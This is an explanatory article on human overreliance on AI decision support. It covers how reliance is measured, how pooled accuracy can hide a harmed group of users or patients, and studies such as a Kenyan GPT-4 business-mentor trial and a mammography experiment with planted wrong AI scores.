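# Overreliance on AI decision support: how it differs between groups of users, and how average accuracy can hide it

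## What overreliance is and which groups are compared

AI decision support is software that gives a person a suggestion, score or warning about a case and leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use it to help read scans, courts to estimate the risk of reoffending, and child-welfare agencies to screen reports of neglect. Overreliance means following such advice when it is wrong, in a case the person would or could have decided correctly without it. The harm falls on the people the decision is about, and how often the error happens depends partly on who is using the software.

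Suppose a trainee and a specialist in radiology read the same mammogram, which shows a mass that needs a biopsy, but the software wrongly grades the mass as benign. The specialist looks again at its ragged edge, disregards the grade and orders the biopsy. The trainee was also inclined to order one, but decides that the software is probably right and sends the woman home. The trainee has over-relied on the software by accepting its wrong advice. On the next scan, the software correctly marks a small cancer, but the specialist is sure that it is a fold of normal tissue and dismisses the mark. This is underreliance, which means rejecting correct AI advice and deciding wrongly as a result. Underreliance can do just as much damage. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis and so contributes to preventable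 deaths.

### The four outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and the user can follow it or reject it.

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct decision | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Correct decision, provided the user's own answer is right |

The grid doesn't show what the user would have decided alone. To find that out, experimenters usually borrow a design from older research on advice-taking, in which a "judge" makes the decision and an "advisor" offers an opinion. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how recent studies put AI in the advisor's place. In the common two-step version, the user answers, sees the advice and answers again.

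Researchers can classify reliance more exactly if they record the user's answer before showing the AI's advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues proposed a scheme for this in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) divides it into four outcomes. A user who was right at first and then sees wrong advice either keeps the answer (correct self-reliance) or changes it (overreliance). A user who was wrong at first and then sees right advice either changes the answer (correct AI reliance) or keeps it (incorrect self-reliance, or underreliance).

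Agreeing with the AI is therefore not always overreliance. A specialist who agrees with an accurate system on 95 scans out of 100 may have reached all 95 answers alone. Agreement with a wrong suggestion is harder to interpret. If the trainee already thought the mass was benign before seeing the software's grade, the woman would have been sent home even without the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that they treated such cases differently. Ten used an older method that counts any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. Another ten used the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues, which excludes cases like the trainee's.

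Trainees make more mistakes unaided than specialists do, and some of those mistakes will match the software's. Counting every agreement with wrong advice will therefore make trainees look more suggestible than they are. The stricter count excludes these matches, but it may miss cases where the software's suggestion stopped a trainee from reconsidering a wrong answer.

When people change their answer to match the AI's, they may be relying on it appropriately or too much, and telling which requires checking the answer against the truth. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI help, the experts gave up their own independent assessment for a contradictory AI recommendation. The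 change improved the estimate in 29 of those cases. The other 38, about 7% of the 560 estimates, were overreliance.

In daily work, users often give no answer before seeing the AI's advice, because the advice appears together with the case. Researchers then have to infer what users could have decided alone by comparing users who have the AI with the same or similar users working without it.

### Automation bias and deference

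Overreliance is an outcome with several causes. One is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. Some writers use the term more broadly. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review centred on health care, applies it to the tendency to over-rely on automation in general.

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into two forms, according to what the user does with contrary evidence. In the weak form, the trainee never examines the edge of the mass. In the strong form, the trainee examines it, finds it suspicious and follows the software anyway. Both forms require that the user could reasonably have consulted the evidence. An operator whose workload makes checking impossible may also follow wrong advice, but Jovchevski and colleagues would not call that automation bias.

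Deference means following the AI whether or not it is right. It can be sensible. If a trainee reads 80 scans in 100 correctly and the software reads 95 correctly, always following the software gives the trainee 15 more correct readings. But the trainee still over-relies on the software whenever it misreads a scan that the trainee alone would have read correctly. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational where a system is reliably and significantly better than people at a task they cannot check. Deference does not always come from trust, however. They cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because they reduced their own professional risk.

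Some of people's apparent response to AI may be how they respond to advice from any source. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label. Algorithm aversion, the habit of discounting a system after seeing it err even when it outperforms human judgment, leads instead to underreliance.

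Research on automation bias began in aviation. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots complied, compared with 25% who made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. *Automation*, a final report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, who worked with Mosier, describes a laboratory study in which 80 undergraduates monitored gauges and a map in a simplified flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. The students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. But on six events for which the aid gave no alert, they missed an average of 2.44, while the unaided students missed 0.18. Skitka calls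 these misses omission errors. On six other events, the aid's instruction contradicted the instruments, which the students knew were always accurate. They followed the aid on an average of 3.92 of these events, which Skitka calls commission errors. Accounting researchers developed similar concerns about office work. In *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022) write that Arnold and Sutton developed their original theory in 1998 to explain why large professional firms had almost entirely abandoned the expert systems they had promoted a decade earlier.

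### Users and the people they decide about

This subject involves two kinds of group that are easy to confuse. A cohort is a group of the system's users, such as trainees, specialists or speakers of one language, and cohorts differ in what they do with the system's advice. The quality of the advice can also vary between subgroups, which are groups of the people or cases being decided about, such as patients with dark skin.

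Sánchez describes a case of the latter. A commercial algorithm in American health care selected patients for extra help, using past spending as a proxy for illness. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm selected too few Black patients. The flaw was in the choice of what to predict, which users could not see. Replacing novice users with experts would not have improved the advice about Black patients.

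The two differences can also compound. Suppose a system is wrong on 5% of scans from one kind of patient and 20% from another, and that specialists follow wrong advice 30% of the time and trainees 60%. Specialists will then follow wrong advice on 1.5% of scans from the first kind of patient, while trainees will do so on 12% of scans from the second, eight times as often. Comparing all trainees with all specialists, or the two kinds of patient across all users, would not reveal a gap that large. The calculation assumes that users are equally likely to follow wrong advice for either kind of patient, which may be false.

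Grouping users by experience is also difficult because "novice" has meant at least four things. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, an experiment on diagnosing ear infections, the least experienced participants were medical students. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) calls 68 of its 80 physicians novices. A consultant with twenty years of practice is also a novice when first using an AI tool.

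These people differ in knowledge and experience. A lay person shown a mammogram has little more than a guess to abandon, so following the software, however often, can hardly be overreliance in the strict sense. A medical student has relevant knowledge but has not yet been responsible for a patient. A junior doctor has some knowledge and some experience of that responsibility, and may be working quickly. The consultant can recognise a bad suggestion but does not yet know where the tool tends to fail. Evidence that crowd workers follow wrong advice is therefore weak evidence about trainee radiologists. In half of the experiments in the review, researchers acknowledged the limits of recruiting lay people for tasks outside their expertise.

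### Two expectations about experience

Many researchers expect novices to be at greater risk because they lack the knowledge to catch errors. The theory of technology dominance, as Sutton and colleagues restate it, develops this view. They define reliance as taking a system's processes and output into one's own decision, whether the result is good or bad. Among users with low to moderate experience of the task, they expect the less experienced to rely more. They also expect a mismatch between the system's expertise and the user's to cause harm, with a greater risk of a poor decision the less expert the user is. They argue that this happens because novices spend more mental effort on operating the system than on the decision, draw on surface knowledge and misjudge how much they know. When user and system are well matched, they expect greater reliance to improve decisions. If they are right,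 an expert-level tool is safest with expert users, which is a problem for anyone who buys one to make up for a shortage of experts.

The ear-infection experiment fits this expectation. Its index of automation bias, on which a value above 1 means that the AI was misleading the users, was 1.4 for medical students and fell with each step in clinical experience, to 0.9 for doctors with eleven years or more. But the students also scored highest on a companion index of keeping a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice, at 1.1 against 0.68 for the most experienced doctors. Because the students did worse on both indices, their problem seems to be difficulty in telling good advice from bad more than a tendency to defer to the AI.

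The opposing view is that experience offers little protection against overreliance because it brings routine and misplaced confidence. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, draws on work by Goddard and colleagues to support both views. Reliance falls as people gain experience and confidence in their own decisions, but growing familiarity with a technology can also desensitise clinicians, until they doubt their instincts and accept inaccurate information from it. In a study that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Even Sutton and colleagues expect that experts who can opt out of a decision whenever they trust the system will stop taking part over time, lose practice and become more like novices.

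Confidence in one's own judgment can also cause the opposite error, underreliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering quiz questions with AI help. Weak teams relied on the AI too much, strong teams relied on it too little, and middling teams had the best balance. Overall, teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from right advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially correct. A skilled group can therefore have a low rate of overreliance and still fail to use much of the AI's helpful advice.

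The two expectations conflict less than they seem to, because they partly concern different kinds of experience. Knowledge of the task lets a radiologist catch a wrong grade, while routine and desensitisation come from long use of the tool. An experiment that gives every participant an unfamiliar system for an afternoon can test whether task knowledge protects against overreliance, but it provides little evidence about how years of daily use affect vigilance. If routine is the stronger influence, overreliance should rise with time spent using a particular tool, especially in omission errors, where nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

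## How results are broken down by group, and how an average hides a failing one

Whether experience protects people from wrong advice depends on what they do when the AI is wrong. A single accuracy figure for people working with an AI mixes those cases with the far more common ones where they should follow its advice. The same gain in overall accuracy can come from people adopting right advice more often or from getting better at telling right advice from wrong (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*), but only the second protects them when the AI is wrong.

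### The accuracy formula

Three numbers determine how accurate a cohort is with the AI. Let *a* be the share of cases on which the AI is right, *c* the cohort's right-advice accuracy and *w* its wrong-advice accuracy. Then:

cohort accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)·w

If the AI is right on 90% of cases, each point a cohort gains in accuracy on right advice adds 0.9 points to its overall accuracy, while each point it gains on wrong advice adds only 0.1. A cohort could lose nearly nine points on wrong advice for each point it gained on right advice and still look better overall. Pooled accuracy is the average of the cohorts' accuracies, weighted by each cohort's share of the decisions. A small cohort that does badly on wrong advice therefore has little effect on the pooled figure, because it makes few of the decisions and the AI is wrong on few of those.

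In an invented hospital, the AI is right on 90% of cases, and novices make 30% of the decisions. With the AI's advice, novices decide correctly in 95% of the cases where the AI is right and 15% of those where it is wrong. Without the AI, they decide 60% of all cases correctly, and 50% of the cases the AI gets wrong. Experts with the AI's advice decide correctly in 92% of the cases where it is right and 70% of those where it is wrong. Without the AI, they decide 80% of all cases correctly, and 75% of the cases the AI gets wrong.

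With the AI, accuracy is 87% for novices (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 15) and 89.8% for experts (0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 70). Weighting novices at 30% and experts at 70% gives a pooled accuracy of 89%, up from 74% without the AI.

| Accuracy without AI → with AI | Novices | Experts | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 60% → 87% | 80% → 90% | 74% → 89% |
| Cases where the AI is right | 61% → 95% | 81% → 92% | 75% → 93% |
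| Cases where the AI is wrong | 50% → 15% | 75% → 70% | 68% → 54% |

In the top row, which gives the average case, the tool helps everyone and helps novices most, with a gain of 27 points. But when the AI errs, novices lose 35 points and experts lose 5, which a manager who saw only the top row would miss.

Suppose one tenth of the patients belong to a subgroup for whom the AI is right only 40% of the time. Its overall accuracy can still be 90% if it is right on about 96% of everyone else. For patients in the subgroup, novices using the AI have an accuracy of 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 15 = 47%, compared with about 54% unaided. Experts improve slightly with the AI, from about 77% to 79%.

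Splitting the results by user alone shows both cohorts gaining, and splitting them by patient alone shows the subgroup's accuracy falling from 70% to 69%, which looks like noise. The harmed group is also small. Out of 10,000 decisions, novices make about 300 on patients in the subgroup. With the AI, novices make about 22 fewer correct decisions on those patients, while the AI adds about 1,500 correct decisions across the hospital.

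The formula also gives the AI accuracy at which a cohort breaks even. The AI helps a cohort when its gain on right-advice cases, multiplied by *a*, exceeds its loss on wrong-advice cases, multiplied by 1 − *a*. Novices gain 34 points when the AI is right and lose 35 when it is wrong, so they need it to be right at least 51% of the time. Experts gain 11 and lose 5, so they benefit from any accuracy above about 30%. An AI that is 40% accurate therefore helps experts but hurts novices.

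All of this assumes that people's behaviour depends only on whether the advice is right, and that their own skill is the same for the subgroup as for everyone else. Real subgroups may break these assumptions in either direction. The cases may be harder for people as well as for the AI, or users may notice that the tool is often wrong about such patients and start double-checking it. It is safer to measure *c* and *w* within the subgroup, if there are enough cases.

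*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. Its estimates imply that people with AI advice were about 5.5 percentage points more accurate than unaided people when the AI was right, and about 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. The advice was right 77% of the time, so people who had it were more accurate on average.

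### When the mix of users changes

An average can also rise while every group gets worse. Suppose another hospital compares the year before it introduced an AI tool with the year after. Novices' accuracy fell from 80% to 78% and experts' from 90% to 88%, but the hospital also hired more experts, whose share of the decisions grew from 50% to 80%. Average accuracy therefore rose from 85% to 0.2 × 78 + 0.8 × 88 = 86%.

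This is a composition effect, because the extra experts raised the average by more than the tool lowered it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. With the first year's mix of staff, the second year's average would be 83%, which is the fairer figure to compare with 85%.

The same thing can happen without any hiring. If a tool is optional and experts use it more often than novices, the decisions made with it will look better than those made without it, even if the tool changes none of their decisions. A change in the cases can have the same effect, for example if a clinic starts sending its hardest cases elsewhere. Assigning the tool at random largely solves the problem, because the groups with and without it then have roughly the same mix of users and cases.

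### Who changed their answer

The formula describes results but not how people arrived at them. To find out, researchers compare people's answers before and after they see the advice.

Schemmer and colleagues summarise these changes of mind in two ratios. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of initially right answers that users keep when the advice is wrong. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of initially wrong answers that they correct when the advice is right. Each ratio runs from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on both.

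The invented novices and experts show how the ratios work. In this example, each case has two possible answers, people's first answers are as accurate as the ones they give without the AI, and people change an answer only to match the advice. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI is right on 900 and wrong on 100.

- On the 100 wrong-advice cases, novices start with 50 right answers and keep 15, a relative self-reliance of 0.30. Experts start with 75 and keep 70, which gives 0.93.
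- On the 900 right-advice cases, novices start with 350 wrong answers and correct 305 of them, a relative AI reliance of 0.87. Experts start with 175 and correct 103, which gives 0.59.

When the AI contradicts them, novices switch to its answer 87% of the time if it is right and 70% of the time if it is wrong, which is close to deferring regardless. Experts switch 59% of the time if it is right and 7% if it is wrong. They miss a good deal of useful advice, but they are better than novices at telling right advice from wrong.

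The people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed were less willing to change their answers than either. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they accepted right advice in only 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. Underreliance was more common than overreliance across all those users combined, but the pooled figures don't rule out a group among them that behaved like the novices.

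Researchers need both ratios, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because a change to the system can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared several ways of explaining an AI's advice. People who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw explanations based on the features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made the AI's advice more persuasive, including when it was wrong.

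#### Ignorance and deference

Counting every agreement with wrong advice doesn't require recording users' answers before they see the advice, but it can make less skilled users look much more suggestible than they are. Suppose medical students and specialists each see 100 cases with wrong advice. On their own, the students would get 50 right and the specialists 90. Both groups are equally suggestible, giving up 20% of their right answers when the AI disagrees.

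The students end up agreeing with the AI on 60 cases, of which they already had 50 wrong and switched on 10. The specialists agree on 28, of which they already had 10 wrong and switched on 18. Counting agreements makes the students look more than twice as deferential as the specialists, although both groups switch at the same rate.

A control group provides another measure. If similar students and specialists judge the same cases without the AI, the researcher can subtract their errors from those made with it to find how many the AI added. It added 10 errors for the students and 18 for the specialists, who would have answered more cases correctly on their own. The switching rate is more useful for studying the psychology of suggestion, but the added errors matter more to a hospital deciding whom to give the tool to, because they represent patients who would have been better off without it.

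Using a control group also avoids having people write down an answer before they see the advice, which may make them think harder or cling to that answer. The researcher still has to know what the AI would have advised in every case the control group saw, because the comparison must use unaided accuracy on exactly the cases where the AI errs.

### What agreement rates miss

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) applied many reliance measures to four medical studies in which clinicians answered, saw AI advice and answered again. They report 330 clinicians in total, but the four samples they describe add up to 314.

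Two of the four studies show that an agreement rate can be a poor measure of the AI's influence. In one, 12 radiologists looked for injuries on knee MRI scans, and in the other, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays. Their final answers matched the AI's almost equally often, 71% of the time for the radiologists and 72% for the orthopaedists. But the radiologists changed only 6% of their answers after seeing the AI's advice, while the orthopaedists changed 24%. The AI halved the orthopaedists' odds of error but barely changed the radiologists'.

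A third study compares novices and experts on the same task. Twenty-one medical professionals classified 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, with an AI that was right on 70% of them. After seeing the AI's advice, novices changed a quarter of their answers and experts changed 6%, almost always towards the AI. Novices then agreed with the AI on 82% of the ECGs and experts on 72%, which implies that before the advice they had agreed with it on about 57% and 66% respectively.

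The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the two reliance ratios. When the AI was right and the user had been wrong, novices took its advice about 64% of the time and experts about 23%. When the AI was wrong and the user had been right, novices switched to its answer about 39% of the time and experts about 12%. The experts resisted wrong advice better partly because they took less of the AI's advice overall. Although the AI was wrong on three ECGs in ten, the novices' odds of error roughly halved with its help, while the experts' barely changed.

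In the largest study, 274 endoscopists judged short videos of the bowel. Specialists and trainees both agreed with the AI 81% of the time. When they agreed with it, trainees were wrong 13% of the time and specialists 11%. Trainees also changed their answers slightly more often. Equal agreement rates can hide a large difference between groups, but these gaps are small, and Campagner and colleagues conclude that experience made only a minor difference to how people used this system.

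The two reliance ratios also leave out cases where a user is right, the AI agrees, and the user then switches to a wrong answer. Campagner and colleagues found this behaviour among the less confident orthopaedists, who changed their answers for the worse slightly more often than for the better. They suggest that people who doubt themselves may start to doubt an AI that agrees with them. But the study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 X-rays, so one or two people might account for the result.

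### Testing whether cohorts differ

Two cohorts will almost never have identical figures, so a researcher has to check whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. Researchers usually do this with a test of interaction, which checks whether the effect of one thing depends on another. Here, that means testing whether accuracy drops further in one cohort than in the other when the advice goes from right to wrong. In the invented hospital, novices' accuracy drops from 95% to 15%, or 80 points, and experts' drops from 92% to 70%, or 22 points. The interaction is the difference between the drops, 58 points.

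Some of that difference could arise because the cases the AI gets wrong are also harder for novices. With a control group that works without the AI, the researcher can measure how much wrong advice lowers each group's accuracy on the same cases. The drop is 35 points for novices and 5 for experts, a difference of 30.

Showing that an effect differs between two groups requires testing the difference directly; it isn't enough to find a significant effect in one group and not in the other. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had low confidence, and accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestion was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues reasonably infer that people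 gained mostly by adopting right suggestions, and only a little, if at all, by catching errors. But to establish that the two gains differ, one would have to test the 12-point gap between them.

It can be informative to find that an effect is the same whether the advice is right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined one assessment based on photographs with another based on the car's specifications. The researchers set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether the two assessments agreed or conflicted, so agreement was no reason for extra trust. When participants could see that the assessments agreed, they still followed the combined advice more often, whether or not it was right, so the display did not make errors easier to spot.

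Whether an effect appears to differ between groups can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Many statistical models use odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If one group's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and another's falls from 50% to about 31%, the odds fall by the same factor in both. On that scale there is no interaction, meaning no difference in the effect between groups, although the weaker group has lost nearly twice as many correct decisions per hundred cases. Percentage points show that loss directly, so they are the better measure of how the people the decisions are about are affected.

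#### Too few wrong-advice cases

The biggest practical obstacle to measuring overreliance within a group is that good systems are rarely wrong. If 20 novices each judge 50 cases with an AI that is 90% accurate, they make 1,000 decisions, but only 100 of them involve wrong advice. If the novices would have been right on their own in half of those, only 50 decisions can be used to measure overreliance. Even if all 50 were independent, an observed relative self-reliance of 30% would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

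The ECG study had this problem. Six of its 20 ECGs came with wrong advice, which gives 126 decisions across all 21 participants, before excluding those where the user was wrong from the start. Campagner and colleagues use an index that compares how often wrong advice misleads people with how often they rightly resist it. It was 0.62 for novices (confidence interval 0.26 to 1.48) and 0.13 for experts (0.04 to 0.41). These intervals overlap, so by the researchers' rule the difference is not significant. Right advice was more common, and on the matching index for rejecting it, the intervals are well apart, at 0.31 to 0.84 for novices and 1.71 to 8.42 for experts. The study is therefore good evidence that experts rejected more right advice, but weak evidence that novices were misled by more wrong advice.

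Researchers can get more wrong-advice cases by planting errors or using a less accurate AI, then put the measured *c* and *w* into the formula with the real system's accuracy. But people who see an AI fail often may trust it less than they would trust the real one, which would make overreliance look rarer than it is.

#### Decisions by the same person

When the AI's advice is wrong, 100 decisions by 20 people carry less information than 100 decisions by 100 people, because someone who trusts the AI once tends to trust it again. Statisticians call this clustering. A standard correction divides the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of decisions per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's decisions are. With five decisions per person and a *ρ* of 0.3, the 100 decisions carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. Decisions also cluster by case, so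 if everyone sees the same five errors, one unusually convincing error can strongly affect the result.

An analysis that ignores clustering tends to produce confidence intervals that are too narrow. Some of the intervals in *Under what influence* look too narrow, though clustering may not be the reason. For example, the interval for the novices' agreement rate on the ECGs is 82% to 83%. All 21 participants together made only 420 decisions, and even if every decision were independent, the margin would be nearly four points either way.

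#### Many groups, many chances

Splitting results by group also raises the chance of a false positive. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%. Campagner and colleagues broke their four studies down by role, skill, confidence and type of AI support, which produced more than 400 estimates. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, and they warn readers against generalising blindly from the results.

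Correcting for multiple comparisons widens the confidence intervals. The comparison of explanation styles used Scheffé's method, which allows for any number of comparisons chosen after seeing the data. Its interval for the advantage of examples in relative AI reliance ran from 0.3% to 32.9%, so the true effect could be trivial or large. The best protection is to name a few important groups before collecting the data.

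The way researchers form groups can also distort the results. Berger and colleagues sorted users into thirds by unaided accuracy and found that all three did better with AI advice than alone. But sorting people by the same answers that later serve as their baseline overstates the weakest third's improvement, because some of them were unlucky on those answers and would have improved anyway (regression to the mean). Researchers can avoid this by sorting users on one half of the cases and measuring improvement on the other.

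### An AI mentor for Kenyan entrepreneurs

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a field experiment in Kenya in which the average result hid a failing group. In 2023 Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 owners of small businesses, including farms, food sellers and clothes shops. They randomly gave 322 owners a business mentor that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. The other 318 received links to business training guides. The researchers surveyed everyone's revenue and profit three times before the mentor became available and four times after.

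On average, the AI mentor had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. The researchers then split the entrepreneurs at the median by how they had performed before the experiment. Those in the lower half did nearly 10% worse because of the mentor, while those in the upper half may have done over 15% better. Each half had its own control group, and the mentor could not affect who was in which half because the split used earlier results.

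The evidence is stronger for the loss among weak performers than for the gain among strong performers. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect) is 0.02 for both the loss and the difference between the halves. For the gain it is 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also compared men with everyone else, and frequent users of ChatGPT with the rest, and found no detectable difference in the mentor's effect.

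The weaker businesses lost because they acted on different advice from the stronger ones. They used the mentor at least as much, sending an average of 18.7 messages against 15.5, and the two halves asked similar questions and received similar advice. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2026) reports that every entrepreneur received both generic suggestions, such as advertising or cutting prices, and ideas that fitted the particular business. Weak performers disproportionately took up the generic ones, which often raised costs or shrank margins without bringing in enough new customers. Strong performers picked out ideas that suited them. For example, the owner of an internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner started selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

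That sounds like overreliance, and some of the evidence supports it. Ignoring good advice could hardly have left the weak performers worse off than their control group, so something the mentor prompted them to do, or to stop doing, probably caused the loss. When the researchers introduced the mentor, they also warned people that its advice could be incorrect or unhelpful and encouraged them to think carefully about what to implement.

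Other details in the study's appendix fit this explanation less well. Among weak performers, the mentor raised the share who reported discounts or advertising from 41% to about 53%. But 55% of the strong performers in the control group reported the same things without any AI. So discounts and advertising can't simply be bad ideas, and the harm must come from which businesses tried them or how they did it. If anything, the strong performers relied on the mentor more than the weak performers did, and chose better among its suggestions. When entrepreneurs described the changes they had made, the strong performers used the mentor's own wording more often, and more often mentioned the AI as part of what they had changed.

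Overreliance is therefore a plausible explanation for the losses, but the experiment cannot confirm it. Nobody had judged which advice was right for which business, so wrong-advice accuracy cannot be calculated. Neither reliance ratio is available either, because the entrepreneurs did not record what they planned to do before they asked for advice. The control group shows that weak performers would have done better, on average, without the mentor, but not whether they lost money by following bad advice or by carrying out reasonable advice badly.

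## Mammograms with wrong scores planted: the effect of experience

In the Kenyan experiment, nobody knew which of the mentor's suggestions were bad. Researchers can avoid this by writing the advice themselves and planting errors in it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI system.

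The radiologists graded each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. Category 1 is a normal mammogram and category 2 a harmless finding, and after either the woman returns to routine screening. Category 3 means "probably benign" and usually leads to another scan in about six months. Categories 4 (suspicious) and 5 (highly suggestive of cancer) lead to a biopsy. Categories 0 and 6 are for incomplete examinations and cancers already confirmed by biopsy. An error of one category can therefore lead to an extra scan or change whether a woman has a biopsy.

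The system suggested the correct category for all of the first 10 mammograms and a wrong one for 12 of the remaining 40. According to Sánchez, the first 10 were meant to establish the system's credibility. A radiologist who caught an error on the second mammogram might have discounted all later suggestions, so the results apply to radiologists who had good reason to trust the system when its errors began.

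Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that 11 of the radiologists were inexperienced, with an average of five months of reading mammograms, 11 were moderately experienced, with 13 months, and five were very experienced, with nearly 11 years. Their average overall experience was 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years respectively, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). The "inexperienced" radiologists were therefore new mainly to mammograms rather than to radiology.

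### Nearly equal until the AI is wrong

When the suggested category was right, the three cohorts were almost equally accurate. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists graded about one in five mammograms correctly, and the very experienced ones nearly half. The first two rows of the table give the measured results, and the last two are calculated from those results with the accuracy formula.

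| Accuracy with the AI | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| AI wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| All cases, if the AI is wrong on 30% | 61.7% | 64.4% | 71.3% |
| All cases, if the AI is wrong on 5% | 76.7% | 78.5% | 80.5% |

When the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, as in the 40 test mammograms, the very experienced radiologists are 9.5 points more accurate overall than the inexperienced ones. When it is wrong in 5%, their lead shrinks to 3.8 points, of which 1.3 come from cases with wrong advice. A hospital would need roughly 1,900 independent readings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small. Even then, it would not know that the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones when the AI was wrong.

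The 25.7-point gap in accuracy when the advice was wrong is too large to be chance, even with so few people. Its margin of error is about 13 points either way if each radiologist counts as one observation. The 5-point gap between the inexperienced and moderately experienced cohorts could easily be chance. On this measure, the evidence that experience helps comes from five people who had been reading mammograms for about ten years longer than everyone else.

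The two less experienced cohorts did differ in how they responded when the suggested category was too high, an error that can lead to needless scans and biopsies. On an index of bias towards such suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0, significantly higher than both the moderately experienced (2.4) and the very experienced (1.2).

Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to influence the less experienced radiologists most. In the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, he called it surprising that the suggestions also affected highly experienced ones.

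### How much of the drop the AI caused

The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% may combine the help from correct advice, the harm from wrong advice, and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms. The study can't separate these effects because the two figures come from different mammograms and nobody read any of them without the AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, as Diagnostic Imaging reports.

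The missing baseline also makes it hard to tell whether the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better or were just more skilled. Suppose that, unaided, the inexperienced radiologists would have graded 50% of the 12 mammograms correctly and the very experienced 76%. Wrong advice would then have lowered each cohort's accuracy by about 30 percentage points, and the very experienced would have been no better at resisting it. The cohorts' similar accuracy with right advice doesn't rule this out, because correct suggestions may have raised the less skilled radiologists to the level of the more skilled.

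Still, the wrong suggestions probably caused much of the drop in accuracy. Someone choosing among five categories at random would be right 20% of the time, about as often as the inexperienced radiologists were. Difficulty alone is unlikely to have lowered trained doctors' accuracy that far.

Sánchez describes a later mammography experiment that did include an unaided baseline. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service judged 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, eye-tracking showed that they looked at those cancers less often and for less time with AI. This is better evidence that wrong advice does harm, but it doesn't show whether experience reduces the harm.

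Dratsch and colleagues also used a simulated system, so they could attach a wrong score to any mammogram. Real systems tend to fail on particular kinds of images, which may be hard for people too. If some of the planted errors fell on easy cases, experts had a better chance of noticing them than they would in a clinic, and the advantage of experience may be smaller there than in the experiment.

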